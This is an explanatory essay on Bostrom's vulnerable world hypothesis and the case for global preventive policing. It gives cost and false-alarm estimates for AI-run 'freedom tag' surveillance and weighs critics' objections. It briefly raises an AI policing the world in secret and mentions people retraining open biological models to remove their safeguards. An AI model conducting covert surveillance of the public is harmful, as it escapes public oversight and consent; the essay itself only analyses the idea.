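# Preventive global policing in a vulnerable world, and whether it could be run in secret

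## The vulnerable world hypothesis

Preventive policing is the use of monitoring and interception to stop a forbidden act before anyone commits it. Police already do a little of this, as when detectives break up a bomb plot, but they mostly act after a crime and rely on the threat of punishment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, has described circumstances in which that would no longer be enough and civilisation might survive only by watching everyone on Earth and stopping a few of them in time. The conjecture behind this is the vulnerable world hypothesis, which he set out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

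The worry behind the vulnerable world hypothesis dates back to at least 1955, when the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) quotes his essay in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. Von Neumann expected no general cure and put what hope he had in patient, day-to-day judgement. Bostrom asks which features of the present world would let a sufficiently bad invention become a catastrophe.

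### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since humanity has not been especially careful about what it invents. Humanity also has no way to put a ball back once it has been drawn.

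Bostrom admits that the urn is a simplification. Researchers often have some clue to a ball's colour before they draw it. Many people are also drawing at once, for money, glory and citations, so there is no single inventor to persuade to stop.

Bostrom uses an alternative history of the atomic bomb to show what a black ball might be like. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, on a walk after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current from a battery through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

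To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Perhaps he and Einstein could have convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories without telling the public the reason. But the physicists who lost their work to the ban would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed right. Scientists abroad would have discovered the method for themselves. Controlling the materials would have worked little better. No civilisation can do without metal, and although a government could confiscate window panes and batteries, pieces of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for years.

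After that, people begin destroying cities. In the version Bostrom labels optimistic, the survivors live without electricity or glass, subject to informants and police raids, and anyone who has the wrong materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb, and the danger returns whenever people relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

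The story is invented and is not evidence that any such technology lies ahead, but it shows how much has depended on one accident of physics. The energy in a nuclear weapon is cheap. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that a kilotonne of explosive yield corresponds to roughly $50,000 of wholesale electricity. The bomb has stayed out of private hands mainly because fissile material is hard to get, and no one could have known in 1933 that it would be.

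### What the hypothesis is

The general claim runs as follows. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently exits the "semi-anarchic default condition". That phrase is Bostrom's name for the present order of the world, which has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** No state can monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavours.
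2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motivations.** There are a great many actors, both people and states, with the usual wide spread of human motives. Many of them pursue money, power, status or comfort. A few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, and Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

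The word "anarchic" usually refers to relations between states, which have no government above them. Bostrom applies it to individuals as well. Murder is illegal everywhere and still happens in the best-run countries. Societies can live with this because a murderer normally kills only a few people, but a new technology could make it possible for one to kill many more.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. By his estimate, 15 per cent of the population is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, while the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less and mostly passed within a few years. He deliberately sets the threshold well short of extinction, because a disaster need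 not kill everyone to be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, according to who does the damage and why.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the people who develop it devastate civilisation by accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and consumes the planet. Physicists who have analysed this possibility put its chance at practically nil, but such analyses can contain mistakes. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb test would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had not accounted for a form of lithium that took part in the reaction.

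Type-2a concerns powerful actors, typically states, that have the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. Bostrom imagines a Cold War with a "safe first strike", in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side attacked first would survive relatively unharmed. Even if neither side wanted a war, each would have reason to fear that the other was about to start one.

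In a Type-2b vulnerability, very many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and together their actions are ruinous. The example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive that the emissions expected to warm the planet by about 3 degrees would warm it by 15 or 20. No single driver or power company could cause or prevent the disaster.

"Easy nukes" is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom argues that such people exist because human character is so varied that some fraction of humanity would choose almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating. Their motives could be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom finds it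 plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. No survey supports that figure, but there are real cases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which Nielsen (2025) discusses in *ASI existential risk*, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to bring it about with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people. Aum is good evidence that apocalyptic intent exists, and also evidence that it was hard to act on at that time.

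Monitoring individuals is the central remedy only for Type-1 vulnerabilities. A Type-0 disaster has no culprit for the police to catch, since the physicists are doing their jobs. Type-2a dangers come from governments, and a government that sees everything within its own borders can still launch a first strike. Bostrom suspects that tighter control at home might make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. In the Type-2b case of warming, emissions take time to build up, the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does no great harm if a few escape. Bostrom allows for exceptions within Type-2b, such as an invention that lets criminal organisations grow far larger and more damaging. Both Type-2 cases mainly require states to reach agreements and keep them.

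With a Type-1 technology, by contrast, holding people accountable afterwards is useless, because the dangerous people are private individuals whom no penalty deters. Someone has to find them before they act, but they are scattered through the population and nobody knows in advance who they are.

### How ease and destructiveness trade off

The more damage a single use of a technology does, the harder the technology can be to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom illustrates this with two scenarios that require the same effort. In "moderately easy nukes", it takes five semi-skilled people a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same work produces a biological agent that kills billions when released at a single point. The second is clearly a civilisational vulnerability, but Bostrom judges that the first might not quite be one, since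 most cities would probably escape.

In an illustrative population of eight billion, Bostrom's figure of one in a million gives an apocalyptic residual of 8,000 people, and the 15 per cent threshold is 1.2 billion deaths.

- **Moderately easy nukes.** The 8,000 can form at most 1,600 teams of five. If every team succeeded and each bomb killed 50,000 people, a year's work would kill 80 million, about 1 per cent of humanity. That would be a horror, but it is nowhere near the threshold.
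- **Moderately easy bio-doom.** One team out of the 1,600 is enough.
- **Very easy nukes.** Suppose anybody can make a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and each bomb kills a million people. Then 1,200 of the 8,000, each acting alone, would reach the threshold.

In the kitchen-sink case, hundreds of bombers could ruin a civilisation without conspiring or even meeting, because each could destroy a city alone. The biological case is harsher in another respect, because a police force that stopped 1,599 of 1,600 teams would still have failed.

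### What Bostrom claims, and what he leaves open

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the world is vulnerable, but adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter version for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, takes the same position. The hypothesis concerns what happens if the semi-anarchic default condition persists, so its truth would not mean that civilisation is doomed. One way to avoid that outcome is to change the condition.

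Bostrom also limits his conclusion about policy. He holds that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for much stronger preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favour but that others may outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Two people who accept every step of the argument could therefore reasonably give it very different weight if one thinks the hypothesis 5 per cent likely and the other 60 per cent. Bostrom does not judge whether these powers would be desirable all things considered. He says almost nothing about their drawbacks because he considers them already well known, and he warns readers not to take this silence for dismissal. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this approach in a blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), arguing that anyone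 who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should also look for unfamiliar harms.

### The friendly alternative

Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. He defines it as the claim that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic default condition continues. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology take something like this for granted, and says he did too for most of his life.

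Nielsen's friendly world hypothesis is deliberately stronger than a denial of Bostrom's claim. Someone who put the chance of devastation at about even would reject the vulnerable world hypothesis, which requires devastation to be extremely likely, but would hardly call the world friendly. Nielsen prefers to treat the two hypotheses as separate positions, each interesting in its own right, with a continuum between them. They also define disaster differently. Nielsen writes of civilisation being extinguished, and Bostrom of 15 per cent of people dying. If some future technology made it nearly certain that a plague would kill a third of humanity, and nothing worse ever happened, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by the letter of Nielsen's. Nielsen calls his wording rough, so this difference doesn't matter much, but two people arguing about whether the world is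 "vulnerable" may have quite different disasters in mind.

Hanson's main complaint is that there is so little evidence to decide between the two views. He had not seen a data series showing that guns, germs, bombs or hacking are letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though many people say they are. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who found that the lethality of weapons rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. Nielsen adds a broader point for the friendly side, that over the past four centuries technology has greatly increased what one person can do and violence between people has fallen.

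These observations should lower one's confidence that the world is steadily getting more vulnerable. They are weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, which concerns a capability that may appear suddenly. Damage by small groups would stay flat in a vulnerable world until someone drew the black ball, just as it would in a friendly world. Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen fire, and the idea of it would seem absurd to them. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole landscape alight. (Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.)

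Evidence that the world is vulnerable is no more conclusive. Nielsen uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, easily followed procedure that could end humanity or come close to it, and he accepts that nobody yet knows of one. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Several scientists who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up. On biological weapons more generally, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, finds that the need for laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment is still a barrier to misuse, though a weakening one. Current conditions are therefore some distance from "moderately easy bio-doom".

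Further evidence of this kind may shift opinion without settling the matter, because the vulnerable world hypothesis covers every technology that humanity might reach, and no one can survey them all. A sceptic could fairly ask to see a working recipe for ruin, but a responsible person who had one would not publish it. So people fall back on intuition, which according to Nielsen depends heavily on training, since physicists and chemists have met many surprises latent in nature and economists have met fewer. Expert intuition has also failed. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

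There may be no fixed fact about whether recipes for ruin exist. Whether a pathogen is one depends on how many people are already immune to it, and whether long-range missiles are one may depend on whether somebody has already built an effective shield. For such reasons, Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, now prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, and treats vulnerability as a matter of degree that changes with technology and institutions. He suggests that in 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but could not threaten human existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, at enormous expense, and by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller actors. Nielsen thinks it likely that someone will eventually find a recipe for ruin, though he offers this only as a judgement.

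If the world turned out to need global preventive policing, an AI might do it openly, under a mandate the public knew about, or secretly, monitoring people and stopping dangerous acts without the public knowing it existed.

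## The argument for policing everyone before they act

Bostrom makes his case for preventive policing in pieces, across several parts of his paper. Put in order, they form an argument of six steps:

1. A technology may appear that lets individuals or small groups devastate civilisation (a Type-1 vulnerability).
2. Some of the people who could use it belong to the apocalyptic residual, and no punishment will deter them.
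3. Giving up dangerous technologies, changing people's motives, restricting materials and suppressing information would each give only partial protection.
4. Civilisation would therefore need the ability to detect people who are preparing such an act and to stop them in time.
5. One state that declined to police its own people would leave everybody else exposed, so this ability would have to cover the whole world.
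6. The warning might last only hours or days, while the system would take years to build, so it would have to exist before anyone knew which technology it was for.

Bostrom's conclusion concerns the capacity for preventive policing, which states might build and then hardly use until an emergency came. It covers only acts that nearly everyone strongly disapproves of, such as destroying a city. He says that the vulnerable world hypothesis supports other increases in state power only so far as they help to create this capacity.

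The argument starts from a possibility that recent developments in biology have made harder to dismiss. Nielsen wrote in February 2026 that experts were strikingly divided over whether AI models will be able to design viruses to order, with some thinking the idea is mostly hype and others working towards it. He regards the safeguards on openly released biological models as primitive, since people who have a model can retrain it, and developers of gene therapies have good commercial reasons to do so. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt similarly warned that openly releasing more capable language models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons. None of this shows that an untrained person can cause a pandemic today, and the Belfer Center found that doing so still requires laboratories and skilled staff.

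Deterrence probably works on more people than the second step suggests. Bostrom's list of motives includes extortion, and an extortionist normally wants to live to spend the money. Near-certain capture would therefore deter many extortionists, though not someone who expects to die in the attack. Whether deterrence could prevent devastation depends on how many attackers the weapon requires. If it took thousands, deterrence might leave too few, but if it took only one, the few people whom nothing deters would be enough.

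### Giving up dangerous technologies

Stopping all technological development would prevent anyone from inventing a black-ball technology. Bostrom rejects this option because he counts ideas and ways of organising people as technologies, so a complete stop would end almost all invention everywhere. He thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would lose most of its potential.

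He is much more in favour of giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, which could let people enrich uranium with less energy and a smaller plant. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. His general principle, differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Even if everything that can be invented eventually will be, it helps to invent a vaccine before the pathogen it protects against.

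A ban mainly restrains those who obey it. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, points out that if the United States or the United Nations outlawed laser enrichment, General Electric and Hitachi would probably comply but North Korea might not, so military uses could continue after peaceful ones stopped. Bostrom offers selective restraint mainly as a way to gain time. That time eventually runs out if destruction stays easier than protection however far technology advances.

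The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on this approach too early. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that researchers map the space of possible technologies in advance, identify the black balls, and avoid developing them. He compares the task to repairing a car. The owner sees thousands of parts and doesn't know where to begin, but a mechanic knows roughly what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. He argues that it should be possible to map technology because engineers develop it in discrete steps that build on neighbouring technologies. Forecasters already have some tools for this, including patent analysis, expert surveys and computer simulation.

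Ćirković anticipates the objection that the task is too complex, and cites past claims of impossibility that proved wrong, such as Auguste Comte's claim that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. Such mistakes are a reason to try, but only weak evidence that the attempt would succeed. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb knew it contained lithium-7 and still misjudged how it would react. A good map would also be dangerous, because it would show the apocalyptic residual where to look. Still, even a partial map could be valuable. If it gave the world ten years' notice of a dangerous technology instead of a few days, there would be much less reason to build a policing system before anyone knew which technology it had to control.

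### Changing people's motives

Another approach is to shrink the "apocalyptic residual", the group of people who want to destroy civilisation. Bostrom estimates that halving it would lower Type-1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is so small because we know little about how powerful a future weapon would be.

Take again a world of eight billion people and a threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, and suppose for simplicity that every attacker succeeds.

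| Deaths caused by each attacker | Attackers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

Bostrom suggests that if a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, these five levels of power may be roughly equally likely. A residual of 8,000 is enough for devastation in every row, and so is half that number. A 90 per cent cut, to 800, would prevent devastation only from the weakest of the five weapons, and only a cut to zero would prevent it from the strongest.

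The general calculation replaces the five rows with a smooth spread. Suppose the number of attackers needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on across R powers of ten. Halving the residual then prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between half the original residual and the whole of it. On a logarithmic scale that gap always has the same width, log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. So:

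Share of risk removed = 0.30 ÷ R

If the range R is three powers of ten, halving the residual removes 10 per cent of the risk, and if R is six, it removes 5 per cent. Bostrom says only that the range covers "several orders of magnitude", but values from three to six reproduce his figures. With a residual of 8,000, the number of attackers needed could be anywhere from 1 to 8,000, a range of 3.9 powers of ten, and halving the residual would remove just under 8 per cent of the risk.

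The result depends heavily on the even spread. Someone who expected most new weapons to be fairly weak, and to need thousands of attackers, would think halving the residual achieved much more. The calculation also leaves out time. If a single attack is enough and attempts come at random, halving the number of attackers roughly doubles the average wait, which gives other people longer to find a defence. Bostrom does see a use for screening people's motives in the first few years of a new technology, when perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory can use it.

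If police stopped half of all attackers, this would do no more good than halving the number of attackers, which is why the argument requires extraordinarily reliable interception.

Ćirković worries that policing could make the residual larger. He names this possibility after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of would-be destroyers. Surveillance introduced to stop them could then gradually become more oppressive, turn more people against the world, and seem to justify still more surveillance.

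His main evidence is the novel, supported by scholarship on the fascination with death in totalitarian movements. He does not estimate how many people repression turns into would-be mass killers. Repression is not the only cause, since Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan. Still, the proposed effect gives a useful test for any policing scheme. A system that stopped nine attackers in ten would achieve nothing if its harshness made ten times as many people want to attack. If it stopped all but one in a million, it could provoke a great deal of resentment and still reduce the number of successful attacks.

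### Restricting materials and information

Controls on materials work well when a weapon needs something rare, as real nuclear weapons do, but they fail against weapons made from common ingredients, such as "easy nukes".

Biology lies in between. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers would not own the machines. Suppliers could check who their customers are, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous organisms. These measures involve watching thousands of people instead of billions, and Bostrom thinks it may be prudent to start with such partial solutions. He adds that they cover only some scenarios and may not last. They work only if every dangerous project needs a laboratory or supplier that somebody can supervise, and cheaper equipment could remove that need.

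A secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it. If 100 scientists know of a dangerous method and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one will is more than 99 per cent. A scientist might publish without malice, because he wants credit, believes that openness will help others find a defence, or objects to the secrecy itself. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. Its writer, Howard Morland, argued that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from public scrutiny.

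Scientists have occasionally tried to censor themselves, and Szilard had some success in the 1930s. More recently, a dispute over whether to publish some avian flu research probably drew more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. Bostrom is pessimistic about secrecy, but he notes that successful suppression would not appear in the public record, so secrecy may work better than the known cases suggest. Even perfect secrecy, though, does not stop somebody else from making the same discovery, and AI that speeds up research would probably make that happen sooner.

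### Faster progress and better defences

Tabarrok argues that the urn contains antidotes as well as black balls. Cheap vaccines or better protective equipment could disarm a bioweapon, and stronger buildings or more scattered settlement could reduce the harm from easy nuclear weapons. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, safety depends on which people find first, and Tabarrok concludes that faster and broader research can make the world safer.

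His simplest case is an urn with two balls, one black and one its antidote. Someone who draws one ball has an even chance of getting the black one without the antidote, but someone who draws both at once always gets the antidote too. Faster research also helps because it shortens the time the world has the black ball without the antidote. If the black ball is due in ten years and the antidote in twenty, the world is exposed for ten years. If research goes twice as fast, the balls arrive in years five and ten, and the exposure lasts five years.

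People also have to manufacture an antidote and persuade others to use it. If that takes five years however fast research goes, doubling the pace of research cuts the world's exposure from fifteen years to ten, a reduction of a third instead of a half. Nielsen makes the more general point that discovery can speed up with technology, but society-wide defences tend to move only as fast as institutions do. In "moderately easy bio-doom", which Bostrom expects would destroy civilisation within a few years, even the shorter exposure would probably be too long.

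There may also be black balls with no antidote. Tabarrok assumes that a civilisation with every possible technology would be stable, and infers that antidotes exist. His assumption may be true, but it is close to what he needs to prove. Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin "dominant" if it is extremely hard to defend against, whatever else people have invented. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one, though he finds that implausible. He takes more seriously the possibility of self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop.

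Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued for a more selective policy of speeding up defensive technologies in particular. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers this strategy, known as defensive acceleration, for a world in which terrorists also have advanced AI. Threats of retaliation would not deter them, so somebody would have to build a working defence against each offensive technology. The paper also includes surveillance among the technologies that might prevent harm in such a world, so a defensive programme might still involve watching people.

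A more attractive version might resemble fire safety. Nielsen reports that, as of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on it. That money goes into fire-resistant materials, building codes and detection rather than into making matches safe. Something similar might work against disease. Nielsen notes that high-containment laboratory space costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco, so a rich society that suffered enough biological disasters could perhaps afford to protect most of its buildings. An essay published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, also recommends resilience and early-warning systems over "omniscient surveillance", and cites the private companies that developed mRNA vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic.

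Smoke detectors protect people from fire without monitoring potential arsonists, which is a large part of their appeal. But deadly fires still happen under fire codes, and a civilisation could not tolerate even one failure that led to "bio-doom". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that every means of preventing human extinction requires the power to prevent it to exist somewhere, whether in one place or in many. Defences such as vaccines and air filters spread that power out, and they are much harder to turn against a political opponent than a network of cameras. They seem clearly preferable where they would work, so the case for policing rests on the situations where they would not.

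### Why one state's refusal matters

If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even a single state to fail to police its people closely enough. A state that refused because it valued privacy, or because its constitution protected privacy, might be admirable in every other way, but to its neighbours it would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, with far greater danger.

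This step is much stronger for diseases than for bombs. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of the world's population declines to take part. It contains 80 of the 8,000 people in the residual. In "moderately easy bio-doom" they could form sixteen teams of five, and one successful team would be enough. If each of the 80 instead set off a kitchen-sink hydrogen bomb that killed a million people, they would kill 80 million, far below the 1.2 billion threshold. Both cases assume that the other 7,920 don't move there. But Bostrom observes that people with bad intentions can already look for countries with weaker biosecurity rules, and a country that refused to monitor anyone would attract them.

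Near-universal participation would probably not be enough, and full participation is hard to get. If each of the 193 member states of the United Nations had an independent 99 per cent chance of complying, the chance of all of them complying would be only about 14 per cent. Every member state did ratify the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the gases that were damaging the ozone layer. But Du Pont, the largest manufacturer of those gases, had spent more than a decade looking for substitutes and stood to profit from the change, as Nielsen notes. A treaty that required governments to watch their citizens constantly would have few such supporters. The alternative is for a dominant power to impose the system on everyone else.

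Even full participation could do harm. Bostrom concedes that tighter control at home may worsen conflict between states. Better surveillance might help governments check whether their rivals were keeping to arms treaties, but closing a Type-1 vulnerability might equally open a Type-2a one. He therefore pairs preventive policing with stronger global governance, while allowing that progress on one could make the other less likely.

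Tabarrok doubts that a global authority would use its power as intended. Governments could already tax traffic congestion or stop subsidising fossil fuels, but most do neither because powerful groups benefit from the present arrangements. Similarly, a government that is able to prevent a disaster may not do so. This weakens Bostrom's claim that effective global governance would make the solution "trivial", though not his claim that some disasters would be very hard to prevent without it.

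### Hours or days

States might not get enough warning of a danger to build a global policing system in time. In an example from Bostrom, a leading laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger looking for readers explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. Intense policing might then have to begin within hours or days, but a worldwide system of monitors and rapid-response units would take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support.

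International agreements can be slower still. During the Cold War, all sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet by Bostrom's estimate they spent well over ten trillion dollars on their arsenals, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. He suggests that the useful warning time could even be negative, so states would have to act before the danger was clear to everyone. This could happen if many people denied the danger, or if officials could not explain it without teaching people how to cause it.

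But Bostrom also describes slower cases. A new technology may need rare skills and special equipment for several years before ordinary people can use it, and governments could screen the specialists while building a broader system. Nuclear weapons have stayed difficult to make for more than eighty years. The timing argument therefore depends on how likely a sudden black ball is compared with a gradual one, which Bostrom does not estimate. Nielsen expects artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) to find unknown threats perhaps ten or a hundred times faster than humans have. If he is right, past experience of slow diffusion is a poor guide to how much warning people will get.

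Building the capacity in advance is risky even while nobody is using it, because a future government might abuse it. Someone who thinks sudden black balls are very unlikely could reasonably accept every earlier step of the argument and still prefer to wait.

### Risks and threats

In *Existential security* (2023), the security scholars Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry object to the thinking behind a standing system of this kind. In their field, to "securitise" something is to present it as facing a threat to its existence, and so to justify measures that people would not normally accept. They distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, like an army at the border, from risks, which are conditions that make some future harm possible. If governments respond to risks with the emergency powers they once kept for threats, those powers can spread almost without limit, because possible harms are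 everywhere. Hobson and Corry describe Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign so far of where this leads. They also ask who would get to speak for "humanity", and fear that a global security elite would pass off its own interests as everyone's.

This criticism is somewhat unfair to Bostrom, who declines to say whether the policing would be desirable overall. Ćirković, a critic himself, thinks the other critics have misunderstood Bostrom, because the measures he discusses grow with the danger. A pathogen that could kill billions would also be just as deadly whether people called it a risk or a threat.

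Their objection has more force against building the system in advance. A government that mobilises against an invading army can send its soldiers home when the invader leaves. Bostrom allows that a particular vulnerability closes once people have an affordable way to protect themselves, but later inventions may create new ones. The system is also meant to guard against technologies that nobody has yet identified. On this argument, states would have reason to keep it ready for as long as people kept inventing things.

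## The freedom tag and how reliable total monitoring would have to be

Bostrom illustrates what a standing system might look like in a vignette called "High-tech Panopticon". The title refers to a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century, in which a guard could watch any inmate while staying out of sight. In the vignette, everybody wears a device called a freedom tag. Bostrom explains in a note that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways people could use such a system.

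### From the tag to the arrest

The freedom tag hangs around the neck and carries cameras and microphones that point in several directions. Bostrom presents it as a slightly more advanced relative of things people already wear or carry, such as ankle tags for offenders, police bodycams and mobile phones. The system works as follows:

1. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio.
2. AI software interprets the feed in real time. It classifies what the wearer is doing, how his hands are moving, which objects are nearby and other clues to the situation.
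3. If the software detects suspicious activity, it relays the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", which are vast office complexes that never close.
4. A "freedom officer" at the station watches the video, listens to the sound and decides what to do. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police rapid-response unit or a drone.
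5. A few wearers refuse to stop after repeated warnings. The police may then arrest them, or the authorities may impose some other penalty.

People would be allowed to take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, including most indoor spaces and vehicles. Encrypting messages would offer no protection, because the cameras would capture everything a person typed and everything on the screen.

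To protect privacy, software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until an investigator needs them. AI and human overseers also watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says the details are only illustrative. For example, a pair of glasses could replace the necklace and also be useful to the wearer.

He also mentions a smaller version, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. He imagines that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter, and he suggests tags as a partial substitute for prison. If one in a million of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people is a plotter, there are about 8,300 plotters. A list with a hundred innocent people for each plotter would hold about 840,000 names, or roughly one person in 10,000.

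Tagging only suspects would be far less intrusive than tagging everyone. But the authorities would have to know whom to suspect, and the argument for watching everyone rests on the premise that they don't. A single plotter missing from the list would be enough to defeat the scheme if the weapon needs only one user.

### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored continuously for less than 1 per cent of world output. For 8.3 billion people, that would cost $1.16 trillion a year. This is just under 1 per cent of world output at market exchange rates (roughly $120 trillion a year), and a little over half of 1 per cent at purchasing-power rates (somewhat more than $200 trillion), which allow for a dollar buying more in poor countries.

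Bostrom's claim has become easier to defend since he made it. In 2019 the world had about 7.7 billion people and an output of about $87 trillion at market rates, so the same system would have cost about 1.2 per cent of output. The share would have been below 1 per cent only at purchasing-power rates. Market rates are probably the better guide to the cost of cameras and computing, which sell for similar prices everywhere, while purchasing-power rates are better for estimating the cost of local staff.

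Whether anyone could run the system for $140 a person is a separate question. Google's 2025 list price per token (a small unit of data) for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then one of its cheapest AI models, gives a rough idea of the cost of the AI alone.

- **Video.** The model sampled one frame a second and counted each frame as 258 tokens. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so one camera would produce about 8.1 billion tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, that costs about $810.
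- **Audio.** Each second of sound counted as 32 tokens, which makes about 1 billion tokens a year. At $0.30 per million, that costs about $300.

The total is about $1,110 per person per year, eight times Bostrom's figure. For the whole world, that is about $9.2 trillion a year, or nearly 8 per cent of output. This covers only one of the tag's several cameras and excludes hardware, data transmission, storage and police. One frame a second might also be too slow to follow what someone's hands are doing.

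A real system would filter the footage first. Simple software inside the tag could discard the hours when the wearer is asleep or sitting still. If the larger model examined only a tenth of the footage, its share of the cost would fall to about $110. Governments buying on this scale would also expect a discount, and the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling fast. A cost of a few hundred dollars a person therefore looks realistic, and $140 may not be far off. Filtering would make the monitoring less reliable, though, because software that discards most of the footage may discard the part that matters.

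Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall. If it worked as intended, it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, so governments could spend less on police, courts and prisons. But those savings depend on using the tags against ordinary crime, and a government that kept to the narrow purpose Bostrom's argument supports would pay much closer to the full price.

### False alarms

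Almost everyone the system watched would be innocent, so even a very accurate AI would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one innocent person in a thousand triggers an alert each day, such as a farmer mixing chemicals or a teenager taking a battery apart. The system would then produce 8.3 million false alerts a day. An officer who spent ten minutes on each could review 48 in an eight-hour shift, so the stations would need about 173,000 officers on duty every day.

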